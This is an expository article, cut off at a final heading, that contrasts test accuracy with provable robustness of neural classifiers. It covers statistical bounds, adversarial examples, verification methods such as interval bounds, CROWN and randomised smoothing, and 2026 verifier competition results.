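# Guaranteed behaviour on a region of inputs compared with measured test accuracy in neural classifiers

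## What does a test score claim, and what does a guarantee over a region claim?

A neural classifier is a neural network that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. It may sort photographs by the object they show, sensor readings by the state of a machine, or messages by what the sender wants. Developers can gather evidence that it does this well in two ways. The first is testing, in which they run the classifier on examples whose correct labels they know and count how often it is right. Almost every published classifier comes with a test score. The second is to try to prove mathematically that the classifier's answer stays the same throughout a set of inputs, including inputs nobody has tried.

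*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the interest in proof to the discovery of adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Two research groups independently found that image classifiers with good test scores would change their answers after alterations too small for a person to see. The test scores were accurate but had not indicated this weakness.

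### Two claims about one function

A classifier receives its input as a vector, or list of numbers. For example, a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a list of 784 brightness values. The network computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) sets out the problem using a small network that multiplies the input by a table of weights, replaces every negative result with zero, and multiplies the result by another table of weights. Larger networks mostly repeat such steps. A finished classifier of any size is a function f that turns a vector x into a label f(x).

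Training adjusts the weights until f(x) mostly agrees with the known labels of a set of examples, called the training data. Agreement on those examples is weak evidence that f will label new ones correctly, because a flexible enough function can memorise them. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) illustrates this with a program that must predict from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day. The program sees the answers for at most half the students and memorises them. Its error on those students is zero, but it can only guess for the others, so its overall error is at least a quarter.

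Developers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning turns. Test accuracy is the share of these held-out examples that the classifier labels correctly. It is an estimate of something nobody can observe directly. Let D be the probability distribution of the inputs, with their right labels, that the classifier meets in use. The quantity of interest is

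A = P(f(X) = Y), for a pair (X, Y) drawn from D,

and test accuracy is the sample average that stands in for it.

A guarantee over a region has another form. A region is a set of inputs, usually with infinitely many points or too many to list, about which someone makes a claim. The commonest region is the ε-ball around an input x: all points within distance ε of x. When distance means the largest change in any single coordinate, the "ball" is a cube. With brightness values running from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, every pixel may become lighter or darker by up to a tenth, in any combination. Even if each pixel could take only 51 values in that range, the ball would contain more than 10^1,338 images. The claim is

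for every x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

Brau and colleagues call a classifier with this property ε-robust at x.

The statement about A is an average, so it allows exceptions. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong once in a hundred times, and the figure alone does not show where the errors are. A single counterexample refutes the "for every" statement. Testing points inside the ball cannot prove it, however many tests succeed, because the next point might be a counterexample. The statement does not involve the distribution D, so it remains true whatever inputs turn up later.

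This guarantee also doesn't refer to the correct label, so a classifier that is confidently wrong at x can be provably and confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood, as Brau and colleagues stress. When x has a known label, one can ask for a verified region, on which a verifier has proved that the answer is constant and equals the intended label. A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs by calculating limits on the network's output instead of trying points. Maleki and Adibi bound the worst-case margin, which is the largest amount, anywhere in the ball, by which the score of a wrong label exceeds the score of the intended one. If that amount is negative for every wrong label, the region is verified.

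Verifiability is the percentage of a given set of regions that a verifier can prove. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) use it in *NLP Verification* to compare networks that classify text. They note that it gives guarantees over a large set of unseen inputs, but not over the whole space.

### The guarantee inside a test score

It is tempting to describe proof as the rigorous method and testing as the informal one. That is unfair to testing. A bare accuracy figure does, as Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, points out, leave its own uncertainty unstated, but a classical theorem supplies what is missing. Suppose the n test examples are independent draws from D, and the developers fixed the classifier before looking at them. Each example then contributes a 1 or a 0, right or wrong, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of such numbers can stray from its expected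 value:

P(|test accuracy − A| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the acceptable chance of error, gives t = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n). For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, t is 0.0136. With 95% confidence, a test accuracy from 10,000 examples is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy.

The inequality does not depend on the network's size or on how it was built. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the same bound for a trained network and explains that f is a fixed function once training ends, so its errors on fresh independent examples are also independent. The probability is over random draws of the test set. At most about one test set in twenty would give a figure that is off by more than the margin, and nobody can tell from the test set alone whether it is one of these.

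The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many examples, and a margin of a tenth of a point takes about 1.8 million. Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, a classifier that is right about half the time, so tighter bounds are possible for good classifiers. Gorriz also gives a Bernstein-type bound, which takes the variance of the errors into account. If the true error rate is 1%, this bound reduces the upper margin from 10,000 examples from about 1.2 points to a quarter of a point.

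The bound is tightest when the test finds no errors. If the error rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n, a result called the rule of three. If a classifier makes no errors in 10,000 tests, its error rate is at most about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses the same calculation to find how many cases are needed to test systems that extract critical fields from financial documents. Showing an error rate below one in a thousand takes about 2,995 cases without an error.

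| Test examples | Hoeffding margin, 95% | Upper bound on error rate if no errors occur, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.6 points | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | ±0.43 points | 0.003% |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.14 points | 0.0003% |

A perfect test score is weak evidence that rare failures are rare enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers how well a clean result on 520 test prompts for a language model separates a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. The clean result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower, so it only slightly favours the lower rate. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 correct classifications are very weak evidence that a classifier's error rate is below one in a million.

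### What breaks the guarantee of a test

When the bound's assumptions fail, the formula still returns a number, but that number no longer applies to the classifier in use.

The most familiar reason a test score fails to predict later performance is a change in the distribution of inputs. The textbook's example is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then used on Twitter. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of fake and real news articles, measured the effect of such a change. Its best model had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as the best value) of 0.9905 on randomly held-out articles, but only 0.8067 when the test articles covered different topics from the training articles. A simpler model fell from 0.9814 to 0.6996. The simpler model's strongest cues for a real article were features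 of newswire house style, and its strongest cues for a fake one included embedded media and image credits.

More elaborate statistical guarantees have the same limitation. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies classifiers that answer only when a certified rule allows it, and notes that every formal guarantee applies only to the distribution used for certification. When 30% of incoming queries were outside the system's scope, the precision of a rule tuned on the earlier mix fell to 0.753. Reweighting the data can correct for a known change in the mix of labels, but the system then answers fewer queries. If the inputs look the same as before and only their correct answers have changed, the inputs don't contain the information needed to make the correction.

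When test labels are wrong, the bound applies to agreement with the annotators, including their mistakes. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet-1k, the standard benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and that a third of the images deserved more than one label. With the new labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for conventionally trained models and by 5–6% for language models that accept images. The Hoeffding margin for sampling error on ImageNet's usual test set of 50,000 images is ±0.6 points, so correcting the labels changed the measured accuracy of those language models by roughly ten times that margin.

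Reusing the test set to choose a classifier breaks the condition that the classifier be fixed in advance. If developers try thirty versions and keep the one with the best test score, they have partly selected for luck. When the thirty candidates exist before anyone looks at the test set, the standard correction is to replace 2/δ in the formula by 60/δ, which increases the margin for 10,000 examples from 1.4 to 1.9 points. In practice the damage seems to be smaller. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and compared choosing the settings on the test set with choosing them on separate data. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy for all 40 combinations of model and benchmark but barely changed the ranking of the models. The gain was 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and as much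 as 2.81 points on RTE, a small language task.

That result covers random search over thirty settings. Developers who study the feedback and adapt to it can do more harm, and *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) finds conditions under which the test-set size needed for valid reuse grows exponentially with the number of criteria a leaderboard reports. Still, present evidence suggests that reuse is a smaller problem than a changed distribution. Fregonara and colleagues recount earlier work in which researchers rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets from scratch. Accuracy dropped by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, and a shift in the images explained most of the drop.

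Finally, an opponent may choose the inputs. Brau and colleagues describe adversarial perturbations as easy to compute but rarely met by chance. A random sample of ten thousand images will probably contain none, so the test score is high, and it is accurate for images drawn at random. But someone who searches for failures is not sampling from D, so the score does not limit how often the search will succeed.

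Most of the problems that affect a test score do not affect a proof over a region. The proof holds however much the input distribution shifts and however often developers reuse the test data, and an attacker who stays inside the region cannot change the classifier's answer. Wrong labels still matter, because the intended label at the region's centre comes from the same annotators as the test labels. However, the proof guarantees nothing about inputs outside the region.

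### Neither claim implies the other

A classifier that ignores its input and always answers "cat" is ε-robust at every point for every ε, because its output never changes. Its accuracy is only 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes, so stability alone does not make a classifier useful.

The constant classifier is also the only kind that is stable everywhere. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that any classifier on real-valued inputs that uses at least two labels fails to be robust somewhere, however small ε is. On a straight line between two points with different labels, the label must change somewhere, and at that place an arbitrarily small step is enough to change it. A useful classifier must have boundaries between labels, so we can reasonably ask only for a proof that they stay out of certain chosen regions, not for a proof of stability over the entire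 input space.

Conversely, a classifier can label every test example correctly and still fail close to each one. We can construct such a classifier from any classifier with 100% test accuracy by picking a point at a distance of less than ε from each test example and making the classifier give the wrong answer on a tiny ball around that point, small enough to contain no test examples. The test accuracy is still 100%. If the balls are small enough, the true accuracy A is also practically unchanged, because inputs drawn from D almost never land in them. A larger test set would not help, because these errors barely affect average accuracy.

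A classifier can be fragile even if nobody has planted errors in it. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) constructs a task in which the pursuit of accuracy causes the fragility. One feature of the input agrees with the right label 95% of the time, and small perturbations cannot reverse it. Many other features are each only faintly informative, but together they determine the label almost perfectly, and a small perturbation can reverse them all. To exceed 95% accuracy, a classifier has to rely on the faint features, which an attacker can then reverse to mislead it. Any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on this task has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

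This theorem concerns an invented distribution, and how far it applies to real data is disputed. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues in response that the classes in standard image collections are further apart than the perturbations in question can reach, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images exists. It concludes that the conflict seen in practice is "not intrinsic" to the task. This seems right for the collected images, but it does not establish that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible over the whole distribution the images came from. On both accounts, high accuracy does not by itself make a classifier stable.

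A formula due to Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, puts the two properties on an equal footing. Let A be the accuracy, and let S be the probability that a given perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged. For data and a classifier with no bias toward any label, Liu derives the accuracy after the perturbation as

A·S + (1 − A)·(1 − S),

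written here in an equivalent form. With two labels it is easy to read. The answer after the perturbation is right if it was right before and stayed put, or if it was wrong before and flipped, provided that flips are unrelated to errors. Accuracy of 99% with S = 0.6 gives just under 60%. So does accuracy of 60% with S = 0.99. This S is still an average over inputs under one specified perturbation, which is a much weaker thing than a proof against all of them.

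### Certified accuracy, a mixture of both

Researchers usually report a single number, certified accuracy, which is the share of test examples that the classifier labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that every input in a surrounding region of stated size ε gets the same label. The constant classifier scores 10% on the ten-class test, and the classifier with an error planted beside every example scores zero. When ε = 0, certified accuracy equals ordinary test accuracy.

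Certified accuracy is an average over a sample of test examples, where each success rests on a proof that holds for every input in a ball around the example. Each example still contributes a 1 or a 0, so Hoeffding's bound applies under the same conditions as for plain accuracy. If the distribution shifts, every individual proof remains valid, but the percentage can become misleading. The sampling error is often larger than for plain accuracy because proofs are slow, which limits how many examples can be checked. With only 100 examples, the margin is nearly 14 points either way.

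Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier, which may fail to prove something true. It is therefore a lower bound on the share of examples where the classifier is correct and stable. Attacks give an upper bound, because each successful attack rules out an example. Maleki and Adibi report a handwritten-digit network for which attacks showed that at most 48% of the examples could be robust. A fast verifier certified 14% of the examples, and a slower, more precise one certified 22%. Running the fast verifier first and the slow one on the remainder certified 36%, in 72 minutes instead of the 156 that the slow one took alone. The combination certified more than the slow verifier alone because the slow one failed to finish its calculation on some inputs. These results all came from the same network, so comparing certified accuracies from different publications partly means comparing verifiers.

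A certified accuracy of 36% means that the verifier would succeed for about 36% of new inputs from the same distribution if someone ran it again around each of them. The chance that a new input falls inside an already verified region is a different quantity, the coverage of those regions, and it can be far lower.

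## How can a program prove something about infinitely many inputs?

A verifier finds limits on a network's output by calculating with whole ranges of values at once. A network small enough to work through by hand shows how. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the usual name for the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's answer is B when the margin h2 − h1 is positive, and A otherwise. (Maleki and Adibi's margin has the opposite sign.) At the input (0.6, 0.4), h1 is 0.2 and h2 is 0.5, so the margin is 0.3 and the answer is B. If B is correct, the task is to prove that the answer stays B throughout the ε-ball around this input, which in two dimensions is a square with sides of length 2ε.

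### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, one layer at a time. With ε = 0.05, x1 lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and x2 between 0.35 and 0.45. The difference x1 − x2 is then at least 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 and at most 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. Similarly, x1 + x2 − 0.5 lies between 0.40 and 0.60. Neither range includes negative numbers, so ReLU leaves both values unchanged. The margin is at least 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, which proves that the network classifies all of the infinitely many points in the square as B.

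Larger networks need only more of the same arithmetic. To find the lower limit of a weighted sum, the program uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. The whole procedure takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

With ε = 0.1 the method fails. Now h1 lies between 0 and 0.4, and h2 between 0.3 and 0.7, so the intervals allow a margin as low as 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. But no input produces that value, because x1 would have to be 0.7 for h1 to be 0.4 and 0.5 for h2 to be 0.3. The intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x1.

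The program uses an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce for inputs in the region, along with some it can't. If every output in this set has a positive margin, the proof is valid. If some output has a negative margin, it may be one the network can't produce, so the result is inconclusive.

The slack in the bounds builds up from layer to layer. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced a tighter kind of bound with intervals in some inner layers of networks that classify handwritten digits. The limits on the output moved by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by up to 792 in one with six layers, which made the six-layer limits useless.

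### Linear relaxation

The tighter kind of bound keeps the formulas as well as their ranges. At ε = 0.1, neither x1 − x2 nor x1 + x2 − 0.5 falls below zero anywhere in the square, so both ReLUs drop out and the margin is

(x1 + x2 − 0.5) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2 − 0.5.

The x1 terms cancel. Since x2 is at least 0.3, the margin is at least 0.1, which verifies the region that interval bounds could not.

The formula is exact here only because no ReLU switches between its two modes inside the square. At ε = 0.14, x1 − x2 ranges from −0.08 to 0.48, and the graph of ReLU has a bend in that range. Linear relaxation encloses the bent graph between two straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

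λ·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l),

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. In the example it gives h1 ≤ (6/7)·(x1 − x2 + 0.08), and subtracting this from h2 gives

margin ≥ (x1 + 13·x2 − 3.98)/7.

The right-hand side is smallest at the corner (0.46, 0.26), where it equals −0.02. That is much better than the −0.26 that intervals give for the same square, but it is still negative, so the question remains open.

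CROWN, the best-known algorithm of this kind, starts from the margin and works backwards through the layers, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines until only the inputs remain. Song, Luan and colleagues give the steps in full in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026). This process produces a single linear function of the inputs, however deep the network is. The function's minimum over a cube is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. In the example, that is 0.26 − 0.14·2 = −0.02. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the values of λ that give the best bound. Every value between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search can weaken the bound but cannot make it false.

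### Branch and bound

At ε = 0.14, all the remaining uncertainty comes from one bend, and the program can remove that uncertainty by treating the two sides of the bend separately. Where x1 is at least x2, the margin is 2·x2 − 0.5, which is at least 0.02. Where x1 is less than x2, h1 is zero and the margin equals h2, which is at least 0.22. The two cases cover the whole square and the margin is positive in both, so the program has verified the region.

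Splitting cannot verify the square for ε = 0.2, because the square contains a counterexample, the point (0.6, 0.2). There h1 = 0.4 and h2 = 0.3, so the margin is −0.1 and the network outputs A. Anyone can check this by running the network on that point.

| ε | Lower bound from intervals | Lower bound from linear relaxation | True minimum of the margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Intervals prove it |
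| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Linear relaxation proves it |
| 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.02 | 0.02 | One split proves it |
| 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.20 | −0.10 | The point (0.6, 0.2) refutes it |

For this network, intervals can prove that the answer is constant for any ε below 0.075, and linear relaxation can prove it for any ε below about 0.133. The answer is actually constant for any ε below 0.15.

Branch and bound repeats the splitting automatically. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes it as a loop over a list of unresolved subproblems. The program searches for a counterexample and stops if it finds one. Otherwise it takes a subproblem from the list and calculates a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, that subproblem is resolved. If not, the program splits it in two and adds both halves to the list. When the list is empty,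 the program has proved the claim. It can split a subproblem by dividing the input ranges or, as above, by separating the two modes of a neuron, which works better when there are many inputs.

A verifier can therefore report that a claim is proved, refuted or undecided. It is sound if it never reports a false claim as proved. Intervals and linear relaxation are sound because they only enlarge the set of possible outputs, although rounding errors and programming mistakes can make an implementation unsound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it proves or refutes every claim. Intervals and linear relaxation are incomplete, as the table shows. Adding branch and bound makes them complete, because once the program has fixed the mode of every neuron, the network is linear on the remaining inputs and the exact minimum is easy to find.

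A complete verifier can take a very long time to finish, because if k neurons have a bend inside the region, there may be 2^k cases to check. The image classifier that De Palma and colleagues use as an illustration has about 230,000 ReLUs. Good bounds usually eliminate most cases before the program reaches them, but not always, so users set a time limit. A complete verifier that runs out of time also returns "undecided". Like the −0.02 in the table, this result is not evidence that the classifier is fragile.

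### Certificates from a bounded rate of change

Another kind of proof needs no search. It uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the margin never changes by more than L times the distance moved. If the margin is 0.3 at some input, it cannot reach zero within a distance of 0.3/L. In the example, changing each coordinate by at most ε changes the margin by at most 2ε, so L is 2 and the certified radius is 0.3/2 = 0.15. This radius equals the true limit, and calculating it took one run of the network.

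L is difficult to find. A method that takes little computation is to multiply the constants of the layers. In the example, the hidden layer can double a change, because x1 − x2 changes by 2ε when the two inputs each move by ε in opposite directions. The final subtraction can double it again, if h1 rises while h2 falls. The product is 4, which gives a certified radius of only 0.075, the same as with intervals. This radius is smaller than necessary because the two layers cannot both reach their worst case at the same input. In a deep network the overestimate grows with each layer, and Brau and colleagues note that the resulting certificates are typically very small.

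Researchers therefore design networks for which the product is accurate. The example network is one of these when distance is Euclidean. Its hidden layer's weight matrix is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, which is a matrix that preserves all lengths, so the layer's weights stretch every direction by exactly √2. The subtraction adds at most another factor of √2, and the product is 2, the true constant. Because an orthogonal layer treats all directions equally, some change in its input always produces the change that the next layer stretches most, so the product of the constants overestimates the true constant only slightly.

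With more than two labels, the guaranteed radius for Euclidean distance is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2·L, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores. The factor √2 appears because one score can fall while the other rises. Training has to make these gaps large as well as keep L fixed. Each certificate takes one run of the network, but developers must build and train the network for this purpose. The method is of little use for a classifier already trained in the usual way.

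### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does not look inside the network at all. It takes any classifier f and builds a new classifier g from it. To label an input x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate and asks f for a label. It does this many times and returns the most frequent answer. Let p be the probability that f gives this answer to a noisy copy of x. If p is above one half, g gives the same answer at every point within Euclidean distance

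σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved this guarantee and showed that it is tight.

A small step away from x moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same small step, so the old and new clouds overlap almost entirely and the vote cannot change much. The worst case is an f that gives the winning label on one side of a flat boundary and another label on the other side. If 90% of the cloud is on the winning side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from x, a distance of 0.64, and the winning label's share of the vote drops to one half only when the input reaches the boundary. For any other f with the same p, the share falls no faster.

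This proof holds only with high probability, because nobody can calculate p exactly. The program estimates p from a sample of noisy copies and puts a lower confidence limit into the formula, so the proof relies on sampling, much as a measurement of test accuracy does. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and for σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.23. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is still only 1.91. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) state in *LipNeXt* that smoothing requires thousands of runs for each image, and that the chance of a false certificate is usually below 0.1%.

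The proof also applies only to g, so f may still give a wrong answer right next to x. Relying on the certificate therefore requires using g, with its repeated runs, for every classification.

For a given p, a larger σ gives a larger radius, but the added noise also makes inputs harder for f to classify, which lowers p. The usual remedy is to clean each noisy copy with a denoiser before passing it to f. According to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), ready-made image-generating diffusion models achieve the best results. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and classifier together can be treated as f. As *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains, adding a denoiser lets developers smooth a classifier that has never been trained on noisy images. Smoothing for text changes words at random instead of adding Gaussian noise.

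Radii from smoothing are hard to compare with the ε of a cube. In the 784 dimensions of a small digit image, a corner of the cube is 28 times as far from the centre as a face is. A Euclidean ball of radius 0.64 therefore contains only a cube with ε = 0.023. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. This radius allows one colour value of one pixel to change by half its full range, or all 150,528 values to change by a third of one brightness step.

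### How hard the problem is in theory

Deciding whether a ReLU network is constant on a region is NP-complete. The proof converts logic puzzles into networks so that a network has a counterexample exactly when its puzzle has a solution. A method that answered every verification query quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

More recently, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) studied the closely related problem of deciding whether a network's output is ever positive, in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. Brute-force enumeration solves this problem in a time whose exponent is the number of input variables multiplied by the number of hidden layers. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, they prove that no method does essentially better in the worst case. *Random Parameter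 Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) extends the hardness to weights with random noise added, so the hard cases do not depend on finely tuned weights.

These theorems are about the hardest networks to verify at a given size, and the networks people use may be easier. Even the logic puzzles are manageable when they are small. The yearly competition for verifiers includes 100 networks made from puzzles with up to 100 variables, and in 2026 four programs solved all 100 networks.

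### What verifiers managed in 2026

That competition is the best evidence of what verifiers can do in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Each query consists of a network, a claim about a region and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "undecided" scores nothing. Thirteen programs took part, and the main track had 24 sets of queries. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets for the previous year.

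The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and handles many subproblems at once on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that attacks the network and then tries linear relaxation without any splitting, found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. So counterexamples are comparatively easy to find, and most of the progress is in finding proofs. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of branch and bound, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and some query sets exclude those that plain linear relaxation can settle.

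These are the results of α,β-CROWN on seven of the sets:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentences, as vectors | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
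| Traffic signs, weights of ±1 | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs, small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Photographs, VGG16 network | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The collision-avoidance networks show how much faster verifiers have become. When researchers first posed these queries, the answers took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three programs answered all 186 queries with a limit of under two minutes per query, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of them.

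The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN settled every query about it, though some of those queries allowed only one pixel to change. The transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, are about 2,000 times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the transformer queries undecided. Transformers contain several kinds of curved operation that straight lines enclose badly. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. But the set's designers had removed nearly all the queries with known counterexamples, so the scoring was very unlikely to expose a false proof.

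Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that standard programs must hold all the weights and the coefficients of all the linear bounds on one graphics processor. For a network with a single very wide hidden layer, checking 2,048 inputs at once took 27 gigabytes. Dividing the work between two processors halved the memory each one needed.

### Networks trained to be provable

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained networks to keep their interval bounds on the right side of zero. Interval bounds are loose on ordinary networks, but this training made them tight. According to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, intervals still underlie the best methods, although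 much tighter bounds now exist.

Training in this way lowers test accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list six such networks. On CIFAR-10, where conventionally trained networks exceed 95% test accuracy, one of the six has a test accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design has a test accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%.

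Even on these networks, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% of 60,000 queries with up to 1,000 seconds for each. The failures were concentrated in a wider version of the first network, where 14.3% of queries ran out of time. Because of the unsettled queries, certified accuracy does not show which of the two networks is more robust. It is 60.3% for the wider network and 66.0% for the narrower one, but if every unsettled query turned out to be provable, it would be 74.6% and 72.6%.

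### The largest networks

Lipschitz certificates now work on much larger networks than general-purpose verifiers do. Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger helped little. Hu and colleagues built theirs from matrices that stay orthogonal throughout training, and used simple shifts to mix information between parts of the image. They left out attention, the central operation of a transformer, because its rate of change is hard to limit. Their ImageNet networks have between one and two billion parameters. At a Euclidean radius of 1, their certified accuracy is up to 8 percentage points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks.

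Randomised smoothing does not have this limit because it only requires running the classifier. It works with any network fast enough to run thousands of times on each input.

Exact verification is currently out of reach for language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates guaranteed bounds for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, but only for the attention step in each of its first two layers. CROWN gave tighter bounds than plain intervals on small models but looser ones on GPT-2.

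## What can a high test score hide that a check of the region reveals?

A classifier can have a high test score and still misclassify images very close to almost every test image. Random changes to the test images rarely expose these errors, because the errors can occupy a tiny share of the space around each image.

### Why random tests miss small pockets of error

If a fraction v of the points in a region get the wrong label, finding one of them with 95% probability takes about 3/v random points, by the rule of three. The two-input network from the last section mislabels an eighth of the square for ε = 0.2, so 23 random points are enough. For ε = 0.151, just past the true limit of 0.15, it mislabels about one point in 300, so finding one takes about 900 random points.

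When each input has hundreds of values, the misclassified share of a region can be too small for random testing to find in practice. Take a classifier of 784-pixel images whose margin is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights that differ only in sign. Suppose the margin falls to zero when every pixel moves by ε/2 in its unfavourable direction. An opponent who may change each pixel by up to ε can then cause an error with just over half the allowed change. Random changes within the same limit mostly cancel, because some raise the margin and others lower it. By Hoeffding's inequality, a random point in the region is misclassified with probability at most e^(−784/8), which is less than one in 10^42.

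An attacker can search for errors deliberately by calculating how the margin responds to a small change in each pixel, then moving every pixel in the direction that lowers the margin. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeats this in small steps and moves the image back into the ball whenever a step takes it outside.

Brau and colleagues point out that such failures can happen without anyone intending them. When a lens yellows or a sensor loses its calibration, many input values shift together in a fixed pattern, so the changes may not cancel out. Most patterns won't lead to a pocket of errors, but if one does, the classifier may fail repeatedly until someone repairs the sensor. The old test score doesn't reflect these failures because the test examples came from a working sensor.

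### Adversarial examples

Two groups discovered adversarial examples. Biggio and colleagues (2013) treated evading a classifier as a minimisation problem, and their attacks misled neural networks and support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. Szegedy and colleagues studied deep image classifiers and introduced the name. According to Brau and colleagues, Szegedy's group partly explained adversarial examples by finding that the limits on how much the layers could amplify a change in the input were very large.

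Brau and colleagues illustrate the effect on a photograph from CIFAR-10. A conventional network gives the photograph a margin of 10.2, but it falls to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over the photograph's 3,072 colour values, alters each by about a third of one brightness step. A Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same photograph. So a large margin is weak evidence of robustness unless one also knows how fast it can fall.

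### Attacks give an upper limit, proofs a lower one

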